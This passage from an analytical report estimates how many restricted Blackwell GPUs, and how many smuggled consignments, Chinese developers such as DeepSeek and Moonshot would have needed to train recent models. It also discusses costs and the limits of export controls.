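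This makes it very hard to deny that the companies had access to Blackwells. It does not prove that they did all the training on them, since a developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on another. That could also reconcile the V4-Flash result with Huawei's statement. More importantly, nobody can tell from the numbers where the chips were. A rented cluster in Malaysia leaves the same traces as a cluster of smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, and most such rentals were probably lawful until November 2026.

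Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwells it would have taken to train each model in about two to three months. It based these estimates on the model's size and the amount of training text, and assumed the chips ran at 35% of full speed. The last column converts its best estimates into the 50-server consignments used in the illustrative plan.

| Model | Developer | Blackwell GPUs | Consignments of 400 GPUs |
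|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 3–4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 5–7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 5–8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 2 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 3–5 |

The estimates for the two V4 models add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 GPUs, which agrees well with The Information's "several thousand". The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The ranges around the best estimates are wide, up to 8,000 GPUs for Kimi K3.

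These clusters are much smaller than the one in the illustrative plan, which is the most serious weakness in the case for fragility. Eight consignments would be enough to build a cluster as large as any of the best estimates. If each consignment had an 85% chance of arriving and losses were independent, a developer that ordered 12 would have a 98% chance of receiving at least eight. The developer might also only have to wait a few days, instead of a few weeks, for a single channel to deliver. Training leading Chinese models evidently does not yet require 16,000 smuggled GPUs in one place.

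Some later stages of training can also use separate, smaller groups of chips. DeepSeek first trained a specialist version of V4 for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then combined them into one model. Training the specialists separately does not require all the chips to work in sync. But beyond final runs, developers need many more chips for experiments, failed attempts and inference. Unemployment Labs thinks the companies' total spending on restricted GPUs is probably in the billions of dollars.

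Moonshot's case suggests that a developer may not have to rely on smuggling alone. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If Kratsios is right, a seizure on the way to China would not have affected the chips in Thailand. The new American rule on remote access restricts such use of chips abroad as well.

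Other Chinese developers seem not to have had the same access, or not to have used it. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper generation. Some of these companies are far richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot. They may have avoided smuggled hardware because they have more to lose from American sanctions, or they may have used their Blackwells for models they have not published.

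All the known Blackwell models also date from before the latest price rises and restrictions took full effect. Unemployment Labs valued the largest of the clusters at $150 million to $200 million, based on about $70,000 per GPU for a project in Malaysia. In December, an eight-GPU B300 server cost $3 million in China. At that price, 3,000 GPUs would cost about $1.1 billion.
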